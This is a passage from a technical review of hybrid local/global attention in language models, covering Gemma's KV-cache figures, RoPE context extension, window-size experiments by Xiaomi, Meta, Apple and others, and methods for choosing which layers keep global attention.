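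The memory figures for the released models don't show this saving. For a context of 32,768 tokens, the Gemma 3 report lists 54.0 GB for the 27B model's weights and 72.7 GB with the cache, which leaves 18.7 GB for the cache. *Gemma explained*, a Google blog post (Ji, 2025), prints the model's layers, which can be used to check that figure. The 27B model has 62 layers, and each stores 4,096 numbers per token. If the pattern of five local layers and one global layer repeats throughout, 10 layers are global and 52 are local. At 8 bits per number, as in the report's caption, the cache should take about 1.6 GB, a twelfth of the listed amount. Even if every layer were global, the cache would take only 8.3 GB at 8 bits or 16.6 GB at 16 bits.

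The 1B model shows the same discrepancy. Ji lists 26 layers, each with 512 numbers per token. An all-global cache at 16 bits would take 0.87 GB, close to the report's 0.9 GB, whereas the 5:1 design needs less than 0.1 GB at 8 bits. The report's figures seem to come from software that kept a full 16-bit cache in every layer, a problem Xiaomi later had when serving its MiMo models.

This makes Gemma 3 look much worse than Gemma 4 on memory. The Google DeepMind report on Gemma 4 lists 1.10 GB for the 31B model's cache, also at 32K tokens and 8 bits. That is about one seventeenth of 18.7 GB, at nearly the same local-to-global ratio, but about 30% less than the calculated 1.6 GB. The 1.10 GB figure also assumes that the software stores the global layers' keys and values only once, since Gemma 4's larger models reuse the keys as values. Storing them separately would bring the total to about 1.8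 GB. In October and November 2026, Bainsla searched the code of the main serving frameworks and found none that stored them only once.

### From 32K to 128K tokens

The ablations compare models during ordinary pre-training, but the saving matters most for long texts. Google DeepMind pre-trained Gemma 3 on sequences of 32K tokens and extended the 4B, 12B and 27B models to 128K only at the end, changing how the global layers represent position to do so.

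Gemma uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the result of comparing a query with a key depends on the distance between the two tokens. Some pairs rotate quickly and distinguish neighbouring tokens, while others rotate slowly and distinguish large distances. A setting called the base frequency controls how slowly the slow pairs rotate. In the 27B model, whose heads have 128 dimensions, the slowest pair completes a turn in about 54,000 tokens with Gemma 2's setting of 10,000. Google DeepMind raised the setting to 1 million in Gemma 3's global layers, which lengthens the turn to about 5 million tokens.

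For the extension to 128K, it also rescaled the positions by a factor of 8. Token 131,072 now gets the rotation that token 16,384 had before, well within the range the model had already learned. The model configuration in *Gemma3 4B*, a documentation page for the Gemma software library, applies this factor only to the global layers and keeps the local layers at a factor of 1 and a base frequency of 10,000.

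When the context grows, the local layers can stay as they are because they never compare tokens more than a window apart. They continue to represent nearby word order exactly as they did in pre-training, and only about one layer in six has to adapt to longer distances than it was trained on. In an all-global model, every layer would have to adapt. This is an argument for the mixed design that is separate from memory use.

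Google DeepMind plots the three models' perplexity against context length, before and after rescaling. LearnOpenCV reads the plot as showing consistently lower perplexity for the extended models. Google DeepMind reports that the models generalise to 128K but get worse rapidly beyond that. Unfamiliar rotations in the global layers probably don't fully explain this decline, since rescaling by a factor of 8 would keep positions within the original 32K range up to 256K tokens. The plot doesn't include an all-global model, so it can't show whether one would have extended better or worse.

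### Long-context scores of the released models

The Gemma 3 report gives RULER and MRCR scores at 32K and 128K tokens for both the pre-trained and instruction-tuned models.

| Model | RULER 32K | RULER 128K | Change | MRCR 32K | MRCR 128K | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B pre-trained | 67.1 | 51.7 | −15.4 | 44.7 | 40.6 | −4.1 |
| 12B pre-trained | 90.6 | 80.7 | −9.9 | 59.8 | 56.9 | −2.9 |
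| 27B pre-trained | 85.9 | 72.9 | −13.0 | 63.2 | 60.0 | −3.2 |
| 4B instruction-tuned | 61.4 | 46.8 | −14.6 | 49.8 | 44.6 | −5.2 |
| 12B instruction-tuned | 80.3 | 57.1 | −23.2 | 53.7 | 49.8 | −3.9 |
| 27B instruction-tuned | 91.1 | 66.0 | −25.1 | 63.2 | 59.3 | −3.9 |

Every model gets worse as the text gets longer, and on RULER the losses are large. The instruction-tuned 27B model answers nine out of ten questions correctly at 32K and two out of three at 128K. On MRCR, the scores fall by only 3 to 5 points, but they start much lower. (The 13.5 that the Gemma 4 report gives for the same 27B model comes from an eight-needle version of MRCR, so it is not comparable with the 59.3 here.)

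The local layers could explain why scores fall on longer texts, but the scores don't support this explanation over others, because no all-global Gemma 3 exists for comparison. The 27B model has only about ten global layers, which may be too few for a task that needs several long-distance steps, and more of those steps would have to cross a window boundary as the text gets longer. A longer text also makes the task harder for an all-global model, which has to pick the right passage out of four times as many tokens. The local layers would account only for the part of the drop that exceeds an all-global model's.

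The length extension is another possible cause. The models were trained at 32K throughout pre-training but at 128K only at the end, with rescaled positions. A longer extension stage, or different data in it, might have raised the 128K scores without any change to the layers.

Post-training clearly affects the scores, because the table compares the same models before and after it, with the ratio and window unchanged. It lowers the 12B model's RULER score by 10.3 points at 32K and 23.6 points at 128K. It raises the 27B model's score by 5.2 points at 32K but lowers it by 6.9 at 128K, so that model's drop between the two lengths grows from 13.0 to 25.1 points. Some of this may reflect how the two versions respond to the test's prompts, but that would also be unrelated to the local layers. Size doesn't explain the scores either, since the pre-trained 12B model outscores the 27B model at both lengths.

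Gemma 4 provides the best evidence that the ratio was not the main problem. The 31B model keeps Gemma 3's ratio and window, yet Google DeepMind found that its RULER score fell only 0.4 points, from 96.8 at 32K to 96.4 at 128K. The 12B and 26B-A4B models have the same ratio and window but lose more, with the 12B falling from 96.4 to 91.2 and the 26B-A4B from 97.3 to 89.8. This again suggests causes other than the ratio and window.

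Even without a control, the 31B model's RULER score limits how much the local layers could have lowered it. The maximum score is 100, so an all-global version could score at most 3.6 points higher at 128K. For tasks like those in RULER, a well-trained model can therefore have five local layers for each global one and lose very little. Harder tests leave room for a much larger loss. The same model scores 66.4 on eight-needle MRCR at 128K and 82.3 on GraphWalks, where a model must follow connections through a large graph written out in the prompt. An all-global version could score far higher on both, but Google DeepMind has not published one.

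## The view that very short windows work better

Google DeepMind narrowed Gemma 3's window to save memory and found that perplexity barely changed. Xiaomi narrowed its window much further, to W = 128, and reported that this made the model better at using distant text.

On this view, short windows help because they give the global layers many more training examples of retrieving earlier tokens. Suppose the token that would help most with a prediction is 400 positions back. With W = 512, the model can learn to retrieve it with a local layer, but with W = 128, only a global layer can attend to it directly. A global head that has learned to find a token 400 positions back may also find one 20,000 positions back.

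### Xiaomi's four models

Before building MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi trained four versions of a model with 32 billion parameters. One used only global attention, as a control. The other three mixed local and global layers, two with W = 128 and one with W = 512. Xiaomi does not state their local-to-global ratio. It trained all four models on 250 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192, then on another 40 billion in sequences of 32,768. It then fine-tuned them on long-context examples and worked reasoning.

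The two models with W = 128 differed in whether they had an attention sink bias, which Xiaomi copied from gpt-oss. When no token is relevant, a head tends to put its surplus weight on the first tokens of the text, but a local layer with W = 128 loses sight of those after 128 tokens. The sink bias, b, absorbs the surplus instead:

weight(i, j) = exp(a(i, j)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(a(i, m)))

The sum runs over all positions m that token i can attend to. If all 128 tokens in a window score 0, an ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 1/128, and the head adds the average of 128 irrelevant values to the residual stream. With b = 7, the tokens together get about 10% of the weight, so the head adds much less. A single token that scores 12 would still get more than 99% of the weight.

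Before the extension to 32K, Xiaomi ran general benchmarks of broad knowledge (MMLU and its Chinese counterpart CMMLU), mixed reasoning (BBH), trivia, mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (MBPP).

| Test | All-global | W = 128, no sink bias | W = 128, sink bias | W = 512, sink bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| BBH | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA | 53.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
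| GSM8K | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 37.9 |
| MATH | 9.5 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| CMMLU | 50.3 | – | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| MBPP | 54.7 | – | 56.3 | 53.2 |

Without the sink bias, the model with the narrow window scores 2.4 points below the all-global control on MMLU and does worse on every other test except GSM8K. With the bias, it beats the control on all seven tests. However, Xiaomi mentions the bias only for the mixed models, so the control probably lacked it. If so, that model and the control differ in both window and bias, and an all-global model with a sink bias might have improved as well. The comparison between W = 128 and W = 512 doesn't have this problem, since both models had the bias. Neither window is clearly better on these tests.

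They differ on the long-context tests. NoLiMa is a needle test in which the question shares almost no words with the hidden fact, so the model can't find the fact by matching words. GSM-Infinite consists of generated arithmetic problems that can be made very long.

| Test | All-global | W = 128 | W = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER at 32K | 89.4 | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| NoLiMa | 49.7 | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| MRCR | 32.5 | 34.4 | 19.6 |
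| GSM-Infinite | 12.3 | 17.3 | 17.2 |

The model with W = 128 ties with the control on RULER and is slightly ahead on NoLiMa and MRCR. The model with W = 512 falls behind on both of these by 11 to 15 points. On GSM-Infinite, the two mixed models score the same and both beat the control, so the narrower window does not explain the improvement there.

Xiaomi also compared the control with W = 128 on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions after fine-tuning on reasoning. The control averaged 42.4 and the W = 128 model averaged 46.3. The comparison didn't include a W = 512 model, so it doesn't show whether the narrow window caused the improvement.

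Xiaomi's explanation is that the tight window leaves long-range dependencies to the global layers, "resulting in a clearer division of labor", whereas with W = 512 the local layers handle some of those dependencies too. Xiaomi also suggests that narrow windows regularise the model, keeping it from fitting accidental patterns. Xiaomi did not test either idea by looking inside the models, and it cautions that the findings are "empirical and derived from our specific experimental settings".

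One reason to take that caution seriously is that Xiaomi reports only one model per design, so the W = 512 model's low scores on three tests are not three independent results. If the extension to 32K happened to go badly in that run, all three scores would have dropped together. The models also had little training for their size, with 290 billion tokens for 32 billion parameters, or about nine tokens per parameter.

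### Do wide windows slow the global layers down?

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, tested the explanation on much smaller models, which they could train many times. Their main experiments used four model sizes, from 71 to 217 million parameters, with a 1:1 local-to-global ratio and W = 128, 512 or 2048. They trained the models on 16K-token sequences, using 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter (not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary). Every attention layer had a sink bias, including in the all-global control, and this removes the main doubt about Xiaomi's comparison.

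They measured long-context ability with LongPPL, which is perplexity computed only on tokens that a reference model predicts much better with the whole text than with a short excerpt. Early in training, the models with W = 2048 did markedly worse on this measure than the rest. The gap shrank with more training, and eventually all the designs came close to the control.

Qiao and colleagues then looked for the cause by using Llama-3.1-8B to measure how strongly a prediction depends on tokens at each distance. The influence falls with distance and flattens out at about 2,048 tokens, but it is still considerable between 512 and 2,048. A window of 2,048 therefore covers nearly all the dependencies in ordinary text that would train a head to look further back, while a window of 512 leaves part of them to the global layers.

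Qiao and colleagues also tracked retrieval heads, the heads in global layers that attend to the needle when the model answers a needle question. In a 4,000-step run with W = 2048, the main retrieval head received almost no useful gradient until about step 1,500. With narrower windows, the corresponding heads started learning much earlier. Other heads in the W = 2048 model were not delayed. They call the retrieval heads' delay "Large-Window Laziness".

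This is good evidence that wide windows can hold back the global layers, but it only partly fits Xiaomi's result. Qiao and colleagues found that W = 2048 was the outlier and that models with W = 512 trained much like those with W = 128, whereas W = 512 was already too wide in Xiaomi's experiment. The amount of training may explain the difference, since even the shortest runs by Qiao and colleagues used ten times as many tokens per parameter as Xiaomi's. If a wide window only delays learning to retrieve, Xiaomi may have measured its W = 512 model too early.

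They also compared W = 128 with the all-global control on RULER after about 100 billion tokens, which gives some evidence on whether a narrow window can beat having no window.

| Model and context | All-global | W = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22B at 16K | 25.1 | 35.3 |
| 0.66B at 16K | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 0.66B at 32K, after further training | 43.9 | 41.9 |

The mixed design is ten points ahead in the smaller model and slightly behind in the larger one. These results and Xiaomi's tie on RULER at 32 billion parameters suggest that a narrow window can match an all-global model on such tasks, but that the large gain at 0.22 billion does not carry over to bigger models.

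### Windows beside recurrent layers

The same effect appears in a different kind of mixed model. In *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues at Meta's FAIR lab alternated local layers with recurrent ones. They call the combination SWAX, after sliding-window attention and xLSTM, the type of recurrent layer they used. Instead of a KV cache, a recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates with each token, so it can carry information over any distance, though less exactly than attention.

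The models had 1.4 billion parameters, were trained on 150 billion tokens in sequences of 16K tokens, and differed only in window size. Perplexity is measured on held-out code, and the last column is the average over twelve short benchmarks.

| W | Perplexity | Short benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.551 | 39.8 |
| 256 | 2.540 | 40.6 |
| 512 | 2.546 | 40.7 |
| 1024 | 2.538 | 40.5 |
| 2048 | 2.523 | 40.9 |

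On both measures the widest window is best and the narrowest is worst, though perplexity differs by only about 1%. On RULER's needle tasks the order reverses. In texts of 131K tokens, eight times the training length, models with narrow windows found around 30% of single needles, while the model with W = 2048 found almost none. W = 128 had the highest average across all needle tasks and lengths, 16 points above W = 2048. Cabannes and colleagues report this as an 88.9% improvement, which implies averages of about 34 and 18.

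They also trained a model with W = 2048 in every layer and no recurrent layers. Its needle scores were close to those of SWAX with the same window, so the recurrent layers in that SWAX model contributed very little to retrieval. But with W = 128, SWAX and the purely local model behaved quite differently. As the argument predicts, the wide-window model had learned to retrieve with its local layers, which don't help when the needle is far enough away.

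A narrow window can have this benefit only if another layer can handle long-range dependencies. When Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues limited every layer of trained models to a 256-token window, the models kept only 20% of their original performance on one of RULER's needle-in-a-haystack tasks with 4K-token texts.

The problem could be less severe with global attention than with recurrent layers. Recurrent layers are less exact than local layers, so training strongly favors using the window wherever possible. Global layers are as exact as local ones, so this preference might be weaker. Cabannes and colleagues therefore also trained 1.4B models that alternate local layers with global attention. Wider windows again lowered needle accuracy in texts of 4K to 16K tokens. SWAX was trained on sequences at least that long, so the harm is not limited to texts longer than those used in training.

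Narrow windows don't do better on every long-context test. On LongBench, a collection of question answering, summarisation and similar tasks, SWAX scored 10.7 with W = 128 and 11.1 with W = 2048. On BABILong, which requires reasoning over facts scattered through a long text, the scores were 4.7 and 7.3. With another type of recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, the narrow window scored 12 points higher on a needle task with several questions but lower on both LongBench (9.1 against 11.4) and BABILong (3.7 against 9.0). All these scores are low, and models this small may be too weak for the tests, but the results don't support the idea that a narrow window improves long-context ability in general.

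### Starting narrow and ending wide

If the harm comes from training with a wide window, a model could train mostly with a narrow one and still use a wide one afterwards. Cabannes and colleagues tried this by randomly choosing a window of either 128 or 2,048 tokens for each training batch. They used only the wide window for the last 10% of training and for testing. The 1.4B model trained with the narrow window in half the batches, and a 7B model did so in three quarters.

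| Model | Training window | Perplexity | Short benchmarks | Needle average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 128 | 2.551 | 39.8 | about 34 |
| 1.4B | random | 2.502 | 40.8 | 34.6 |
| 1.4B | 2048 | 2.523 | 40.9 | about 18 |
| 7B | 128 | 2.291 | 48.8 | 34.8 |
| 7B | random | 2.272 | 49.5 | 37.9 |
| 7B | 2048 | 2.283 | 49.3 | 29.5 |

Random windows give the lowest perplexity at both sizes, and retrieval at least as good as with W = 128. Models trained with them also retrieve well when run with W = 2048, which rules out the simplest explanation of the failure at that width, that a wide window interferes with retrieval at inference. The method needs some tuning, though. When the 7B model was trained with the narrow window in only half the batches, and without the wide-only final stage, its needle average was 30.8, hardly better than with a fixed wide window. Cabannes and colleagues report these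 numbers only for SWAX, so we don't yet know whether random windows help as much when combined with global attention.

*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) did study models with global attention, and also found that the best window changes during training. The models had 376 million to 1 billion parameters and a 3:1 local-to-global ratio, with no position encoding in the global layers. They were trained on 50 billion tokens in sequences of 4K, then on 5 billion in sequences of 32K. After the first stage, models with narrower windows handled texts longer than 4K better. In the second stage, widening the window from 128 improved scores on RULER and BABILong, and 2,048 worked best at both model sizes tested.

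They attribute this to the second stage of training, which changed the query and key matrices much more in the local layers than in the global ones when the window stayed at 128 tokens. Because the local layers could not attend beyond the window, the extra training mostly improved predictions early in the text, where there was little context to use. With a wider window, the same layers could learn longer dependencies.

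This result seems to conflict with Xiaomi's, where the model that kept W = 128 through the extension to 32K did best. But Liu and colleagues started from a model trained with W = 128 and widened the window later, whereas Xiaomi's W = 512 model appears to have had the wide window from the start. The global layers in Liu and colleagues' model had already learned to retrieve before the window grew, much as in the random-window models, which also ended on the wide setting.

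### What a one-token window adds

Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, give a reason for narrow windows that does not depend on training. They ask which rules for accepting or rejecting strings of letters a transformer could compute if it had ideal weights and as many layers as it needed, but limited numerical precision and no position encoding.

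In such a model, a global layer can check whether a letter occurs somewhere earlier, but not exactly where. It can therefore recognise strings that begin with *a*, because the first letter is the only one with nothing before it, but not strings that end in *a*, because nothing distinguishes the last letter from the earlier ones. In a local layer, a one-token window covers only the previous token, because Li and Cotterell leave the current token out of the window. A stack of such layers can check the last few letters of a string, but no fixed number of layers can reach the first letter if the string is long enough.

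Each kind of attention can therefore recognise strings that the other can't, so neither is strictly more powerful. A model with both can recognise everything that either can alone, as well as strings that neither can, such as all strings in which an *a* is directly followed by a *b*.

The narrowest window is the most powerful. With a four-token window, a layer can check whether an *a* occurs among the last four letters, but not which of the four it is. Four stacked layers with one-token windows cover the same distance and preserve the exact order. However, replacing one layer that has a k-token window may take up to k of these layers.

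Tests on artificial languages supported the theory. Li and Cotterell trained small models on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500, with five random seeds and three learning rates. Without position encodings, models that combined global attention with a one-token window made no errors at any tested length on all six languages that the theory predicts they can handle. With windows of two or four tokens, the models failed on some of these languages.

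They also trained a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This model mixed local and global attention across heads rather than layers, with half the heads of each kind. Of the windows they tried, from 1 to 256 tokens, the one-token window gave the lowest perplexity with each of three position encodings. It lowered perplexity by 11.5 to 69.7 compared with global attention alone, while the widest windows gave little or no benefit.

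These very large improvements are probably due largely to the small dataset. WikiText-2 has only about two million words of training text, so a model with over 100 million parameters easily overfits, and any restriction on attention may help. Li and Cotterell treat the experiment as a sanity check.

The theory gives limited guidance on choosing between W = 128 and W = 512 in a large model. With a suitable position encoding, a layer can pick out the previous token inside a wide window, which removes the advantage of the narrow one. In the tests on artificial languages, rotary position encoding narrowed the gap for some rules. The theory also deals with the exact order of neighbouring tokens, and does not predict how well a model will find a fact 30,000 tokens away. It does explain why local layers can improve a model as well as make it more efficient, which might be partly why Xiaomi's mixed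 models beat the control on general benchmarks.

### Apple's repair for short windows

In *RATTENTION*, Wang, Lan and colleagues at Apple (2025) started from the opposite assumption, that short windows lose information and need something to make up for it. They wanted to save memory at short contexts, where a wide window saves none. With their 3:1 local-to-global ratio, W = 1024 would cut the cache by 56% at 4,096 tokens, which matches the cache formula.

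Their solution adds linear attention to each local layer. As tokens leave the window, the layer adds their keys and values to a table of fixed size, S, and it reads from the table with the current query:

S(t) = S(t − 1) + φ(k(t))ᵀ v(t)

output(t) = φ(q(t)) S(t − W − 1)

The function φ is based on a softmax. The index t − W − 1 means the table covers only tokens outside the window, which here contains the current token and the W tokens before it. The layer normalises the table's output and adds it to the window's output. The table needs no extra parameters, but it mixes tokens together, so it can't replace a cache for exact retrieval. If φ produces 128 numbers, the table takes as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens.

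With W = 512, RATTENTION roughly matched all-global models on ordinary benchmarks. In 12B models trained on 600 billion tokens in sequences of 8K, it scored 52.9 on MMLU and the all-global control scored 52.4. Plain windows scored lower despite being much wider, with 50.8 at W = 4096 and 48.6 at W = 2048. In 3B models trained on 2 trillion tokens, the MMLU scores hardly differed, but on GSM8K a plain window of 512 scored 28.0, compared with 33.7 for RATTENTION and 34.2 for the control.

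Wang and colleagues also ran RULER on 3B models trained only on sequences of 4K, without any length extension.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-global | 80.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Plain window, W = 2048 | 73.5 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| RATTENTION, W = 1024 | 73.9 | 53.9 | 40.0 | 20.8 |
| RATTENTION, W = 512 | 80.8 | 66.3 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

The narrower RATTENTION window does better at every length, including 4K, which doesn't exceed the training length. Wang and colleagues give much the same reason as Xiaomi, that a small window puts more pressure on the model to learn to use tokens outside it. The table has no plain window of 512, so it doesn't show how well a narrow window would do without linear attention.

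The results on ordinary benchmarks are harder to reconcile with Xiaomi's explanation. Giving the local layers a second route to distant tokens made the models better. It should have made them worse if models benefit from a division of labour in which local layers leave all distant tokens to the global layers. Both may be true if the table is too imprecise for exact retrieval, so the global layers still have to learn that, while the local layers benefit from a rough summary of the earlier text.

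Linear attention might help Apple's models partly by fixing a problem that a sink bias, which is one learned number per head, could also fix. Wang and colleagues do not describe a sink bias in their plain-window models, and Xiaomi's model with W = 128 also fell behind its control until it had one. Comparing RATTENTION with plain windows that have a sink bias would settle this, but Wang and colleagues did not include that comparison.

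The RATTENTION tables also show roughly how much scores vary between training runs. In 12B models trained on sequences of 4K, RATTENTION's MMLU scores for windows of 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32 tokens were 51.5, 53.8, 51.7, 49.2 and 49.7, with no smooth trend. At 3B, RATTENTION with W = 512 was 5.4 points ahead of the control on MMLU after 400 billion tokens, but 1.1 points behind in the runs with 2 trillion.

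Most of the large-model comparisons in this debate, including Xiaomi's, use one training run per design. With this much scatter, Xiaomi's gains of one or two points over its all-global control on MMLU, NoLiMa and MRCR could easily be chance. The drop of 13 to 15 points on NoLiMa and MRCR when the window grows from W = 128 to W = 512 is harder to attribute to chance, and the smaller experiments show a plausible cause, but it still comes from a single pair of models.

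## The view that a fixed pattern of layers loses retrieval

Xiaomi trained its mixed models with windows from the start, whereas Zhipu AI made half of the layers local in a model already trained with only global layers. When local and global layers alternated, the model lost almost all of its ability to retrieve distant facts. It kept most of that ability when a search chose which layers to make local.

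Results like this support the view that a repeating pattern is a bad way to allocate global attention. A 1:1 or 5:1 pattern assigns windows by layer position, although the layers of a trained model have different functions. It may restrict a layer that retrieves distant facts and leave the next one global, even if that one hardly uses distant text. On this view, developers should give global attention to the layers that need it, or choose between local and global attention for each token.

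### Two ways to make half of GLM-9B local

The experiment used GLM-9B, a 40-layer model, and is in *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on a much larger model. The team had already fine-tuned GLM-9B with a context of 128K tokens. They gave 20 of its layers a window of W = 4096 and ran RULER without further training.

| Layers | 4K | 8K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
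| All global | 95.19 | 93.67 | 85.35 | 75.28 |
| Strict alternation | 94.87 | 54.02 | 8.32 | 6.51 |
| Searched pattern | 95.78 | 92.54 | 70.23 | 53.95 |

At 4K the window covers essentially the whole text, so differences of half a point are probably noise. The comparison becomes meaningful at 8K, where the window covers only half the text.

With strict alternation, the scores roughly follow the share of the text that fits in the window, which is 50% at 8K, 6% at 64K and 3% at 128K. GLM-9B may therefore have retrieved little from beyond the final window, even though 20 of its layers could still attend to the whole text. It evidently relied on some of the layers that became local, and the others could not replace them without training.

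There are 138 billion ways to choose 20 layers out of 40, so the team could not test them all. They used a beam search inspired by PostNAS, a method for redesigning a model after training. Each step makes two more layers local, scores the candidates on RULER at 16K tokens and keeps the eight best as starting points for the next step. After about ten steps, half the layers are local. The team ran the search only once and used the same layers at every length. At 128K, eight times the length used in the search, the searched pattern still scored 47 points more than strict alternation. (The pattern printed in the report has 41 letters for 40 layers, so readers can't tell exactly which layers stayed global.)

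A beam search can miss the best combination because it drops most candidates early. *Super Apriel* (2026), which also mixes several kinds of attention layer, instead uses a formula that predicts quality from the placement of the layers. It then finds the placement with the highest predicted quality of all placements within the resource limit.

### After 190 billion more tokens

The GLM-5 team then trained both versions on 190 billion tokens with a context length of 64K. They also trained two models with recurrent layers in place of the local ones. One used Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and the other used SimpleGDN, a simplified version that reuses the model's query, key and value matrices. All four models kept half of their layers global.

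Besides RULER and MRCR, the team used HELMET-ICL, in which a model must learn a labelling task from many examples in the prompt, and RepoQA, in which it must use a description to find a function in a long stretch of code. The table gives the scores at two context lengths.

| Test and length | All global | Strict alternation | Searched pattern | GDN | SimpleGDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 64K | 85.35 | 65.94 | 83.72 | 76.76 | 81.76 |
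| RULER, 128K | 75.28 | 44.93 | 69.59 | 64.00 | 67.03 |
| MRCR, 64K | 36.53 | 30.03 | 35.02 | 31.72 | 33.03 |
| MRCR, 128K | 35.39 | 28.83 | 33.58 | 30.22 | 31.27 |
| HELMET-ICL, 64K | 77.68 | 75.96 | 76.48 | 76.88 | 79.80 |
| HELMET-ICL, 128K | 77.36 | 63.52 | 74.60 | 74.84 | 81.84 |
| RepoQA, 64K | 69.00 | 50.33 | 62.33 | 65.50 | 65.50 |
| RepoQA, 128K | 65.83 | 39.33 | 51.17 | 56.17 | 58.50 |

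Training repairs much of the damage, but strict alternation still loses 30 points on RULER at 128K and 26 on RepoQA. The searched pattern does better on every test, including the three not used in the search. At 64K it comes within two points of the all-global model on everything except RepoQA. Its largest loss is 14.66 points, on RepoQA at 128K. A search that scores candidates only on RULER may keep the global layers that matter for RULER's tasks but lose some that matter for reading code.

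The losses are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the all-global model has the same RULER scores in both tables, so it apparently did not go through the extra training. The experiment therefore has no control for the effect of the 190 billion tokens, which may have helped on some tests and hurt on others. For example, SimpleGDN beats the all-global model on HELMET-ICL by more than four points at 128K. Second, the extra training used a context of 64K, whereas GLM-9B's earlier fine-tuning had used 128K. This change could explain some of the loss at 128K, so the 64K scores are the safer comparison.

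A more basic reply from supporters of fixed patterns is that the experiment measures how well a trained model survives conversion. GLM-9B was trained with global attention in every layer, so its retrieval heads could form in any of them. A model trained with a 1:1 pattern from the start can form long-range heads only in its global layers. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction, noting that fixed ratios work well in pretraining from scratch but may be a poor choice for converting a trained model. Xiaomi's model with W = 128, which was trained with windows from the start, tied with its all-global control on RULER.

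This is a strong objection to the general claim that fixed patterns lose retrieval. But many developers already have an all-global model and want to make it cheaper to run, and for them it clearly matters which layers stay global.

### Picking layers by their effect on the loss

A beam search needs many benchmark runs. A cheaper method is to measure how much each layer's global attention helps the model predict the right answer. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, present a study of this method that an automated research system designed, ran and wrote up. It uses Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, and a window of 2,048 tokens plus the first ten tokens of the text. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

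Δ(ℓ) = loss with ℓ local − loss with ℓ global

while all other layers stay local. The loss covers only the tokens of the correct answer, so a layer scores highly if it helps carry information from the prompt to the answer. The system averaged Δ over 64 examples of 16K to 32K tokens, which took about 15 minutes on four processors. It then made the nine layers with the highest scores global, a local-to-global ratio of 3:1.

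The test was LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about long conversations. Prompts averaged about 24K tokens.

| Global layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 73.0 |
| Every second layer (18) | 65.0 |
| Nine chosen by loss | 64.6 |
| Every fourth layer (9) | 54.2 |
| Nine chosen by attention pattern | 38.2 |

Nine well-chosen layers did as well as 18 evenly spaced ones. The last row shows the result of choosing layers by where their attention goes, a rule from an earlier method called LightTransfer. It did much worse than the fixed pattern, so choosing layers helps only if the criterion is good.

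However, the comparison with the fixed pattern may exaggerate the benefit. The chosen layers were 1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21 and 34, counting from 0, and the fixed pattern of 0, 4, 8 and so on includes only layer 12. Starting the pattern one layer later would include four of them (1, 9, 13 and 21), three of which are among the four highest-scoring layers. Tang and colleagues report only one starting point, and another might have scored closer to 64.6.

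To show that Δ measures a need for distant text and not just general importance, the study also repeats the ranking with 1,500-token prompts and finds that the two rankings correlate only weakly. This weak correlation is no evidence either way, because a 2,048-token window covers the whole of such a prompt, so the short-prompt scores should be zero apart from rounding.

Li and colleagues use a similar criterion, but their method requires training. They convert every layer of a model to linear attention, restore one layer at a time to global attention, and train each version briefly. The final version keeps global attention in the layers that bring the output closest to the original model's. This did better on RULER than spacing the global layers evenly in both of the 3-billion-parameter models they tested.

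Even so, choosing the layers well did not remove the loss. With a quarter of its layers global, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8% on RULER, compared with 94.5% for the original. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 87.4% to 54.1%, and recovered only to 69.5% when a third of its layers were global. These losses may not carry over to local layers, because linear attention is less exact than a window for nearby tokens. But they suggest that a small model can give up fewer global layers without losing retrieval.

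### Deciding token by token

Any choice of layers, fixed or searched, treats every token alike. A token that completes a stock phrase gets global attention in the same layers as one that refers back to page 2. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LoGo*, trained models that can treat these two tokens differently. Every layer applies a 128-token window to each token, and a small learned gate computes a number p between 0 and 1 from the token's vector. If p is above a threshold, the layer also runs global attention for that token and combines the results:

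output = (1 − p) × local output + p × global output

Otherwise, the layer uses only the local output. During training, the threshold rises when too many tokens get global attention and falls when too few do, which keeps the share near a target of one half. The threshold starts low enough to let every token through, so that an untrained gate doesn't cut off tokens arbitrarily before the model has learned to use global attention.

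Pan and colleagues compared LoGo with an all-global control and two fixed designs that also use global attention half the time. One alternates local and global layers, and the other makes half the heads in each layer local. All four models had about 1.5 billion parameters, and each used its own design from the start of training. The models trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 8K, then on 10 billion at 32K and 10 billion at 128K. The table gives average scores on RULER's eight needle tasks.

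| Model | 16K text, after 32K stage | 32K text, after 32K stage | 32K text, after 128K stage | 64K text, after 128K stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All global | 81.9 | 64.9 | 73.3 | 42.8 |
| Half the layers global | 83.9 | 66.5 | 72.1 | 44.9 |
| Half the heads global | 79.5 | 57.2 | 61.3 | 34.0 |
| LoGo | 85.2 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 52.5 |

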